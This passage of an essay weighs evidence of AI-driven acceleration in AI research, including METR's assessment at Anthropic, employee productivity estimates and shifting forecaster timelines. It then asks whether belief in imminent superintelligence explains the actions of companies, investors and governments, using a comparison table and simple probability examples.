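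METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to an outside check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing staff. Using a version of a common index of AI capabilities, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about

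1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times as fast

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those with access to its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have overestimated, but both figures could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes

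1 / (1 − s + s/12)

times as fast. This equals 1.7 when *s* is about 45%. If AI did that 45% instantly, research would still go only 1.8 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up the other 55% too, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. METR saw no convincing sign of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months, although it said its view had changed during the study and it might have missed some.

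OpenAI published richer data later in November and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of its models' improvement, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He finds that the gap widened between June and October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so faster progress does not by itself prove that AI is improving AI.

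The evidence therefore supports a forecast of much more capable AI better than a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier in response to it. The group behind "AI 2027" lengthened its forecasts at the end of 2025, when its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate to around 2030, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. People who hold a belief as an article of faith don't usually postpone its predicted date because of disappointing data. By August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all put that milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

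News of these revisions soon reached a military audience. On 19 November, Defense One, a news site about the American armed forces, published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An officer who read it could have started planning for superintelligence because of the reported progress in AI research, without any interest in Kurzweil or Good.

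But the evidence that reached the officer was not independent of the movement. METR began as part of an AI alignment research centre that Paul Christiano had founded. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who warned in November that AI might soon overpower humanity, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Mother Jones describes the people giving such warnings as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. A co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, just as Huxley's eugenics doesn't make transhumanism wrong. But people who already expected an intelligence explosion chose what to measure, and believers founded the company they were measuring. Other experts were less convinced. Gizmodo reported that a panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave the tech leaders'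 rapid timeline a 23% chance.

Timing helps to separate evidence from belief. When Legg finished his thesis in 2008, AI had produced almost nothing to suggest that superintelligence was near, so the technology cannot explain his ambition. It might explain much of what Buchanan said in 2025, after two years of rapid improvement. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is an intermediate case. Deep learning was advancing quickly by then, but experts looking at the same results disagreed about whether they would lead to AGI.

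Evidence about AGI probably wasn't the reason for the Trump administration's policy, since the administration wanted fast development both when that evidence looked weak and when it looked strong. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan afterwards dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Over the next year, AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem and took over much of Anthropic's programming. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Trump still called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

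### People who believed the same thing and acted differently

One way to test the four explanations is to ask whether people who did not expect superintelligence soon took the same actions as people who did:

| Action | Expected superintelligence | Did not, or acted for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a major AI laboratory between 2010 and 2015 | DeepMind, OpenAI | Facebook, Baidu |
| Opposed some military uses of AI | Anthropic | Google employees in 2018 |
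| Wanted the United States to beat China in AI | Aschenbrenner | Sacks, Krishnan |
| Argued against building AGI | Yudkowsky | Gebru, Torres |
| Demanded outside oversight of AGI when selling a company | DeepMind | No known case |
| Kept AGI out of an investor's licence | OpenAI | No known case |
| Promised to help a rival that was close to AGI | OpenAI | No known case |

In the first four rows, belief was not necessary, because other people did the same things without it. It may still have affected the timing and how much people were willing to spend. Some of the sceptics may also have been following believers. By 2014 Google, Facebook and Baidu were competing for the same few researchers, whom DeepMind had been hiring since 2010. Strategic Computing is a better comparison, because in 1983 there were no AGI companies to follow.

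The last three rows are more distinctive because only someone who expected AGI had much reason to ask for such terms. A sceptic could still agree to them, as Microsoft did.

A little probability theory shows why the rare actions are better evidence. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company acts on belief in AGI or for ordinary commercial reasons. The company then buys a large number of chips. If 95% of believing companies and 90% of ordinary ones would do that, the purchase raises the probability of belief only from 50% to

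0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Now suppose that the company promises to help a rival, which 10% of believing companies would do but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. The probability of belief rises to 99%. These percentages are invented, and the second result is sensitive to them. If 2% of ordinary companies would make the promise to attract idealistic researchers, the probability falls to 83%. Even so, an unusual clause in a charter can be stronger evidence of a company's beliefs than $100 billion spent on data centres.

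People who shared the expectation often acted on it in opposite ways. Hassabis wanted one careful laboratory, and Musk and Altman founded a second because they feared the first. Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to win a race that Hendrycks thought would provoke sabotage. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI accepted them within hours. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, while Amodei delayed one training run by at least six weeks. Yudkowsky went from trying to hasten the singularity to trying to prevent it without changing his estimate of its importance. Predicting what a believer will do also requires knowing whom they trust, how difficult they think alignment is, and what they expect their rivals to do.

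Some believers made major decisions as if they did not hold these beliefs. Son predicted a singularity and let his fund sell its Nvidia stake. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, then stopped investing in DeepMind when it became expensive and fashionable. Alexandr Wang warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of self-improving AI, but did not say that Meta would slow down. Amodei bought less computing power than his own forecast seemed to justify, in case the forecast was wrong.
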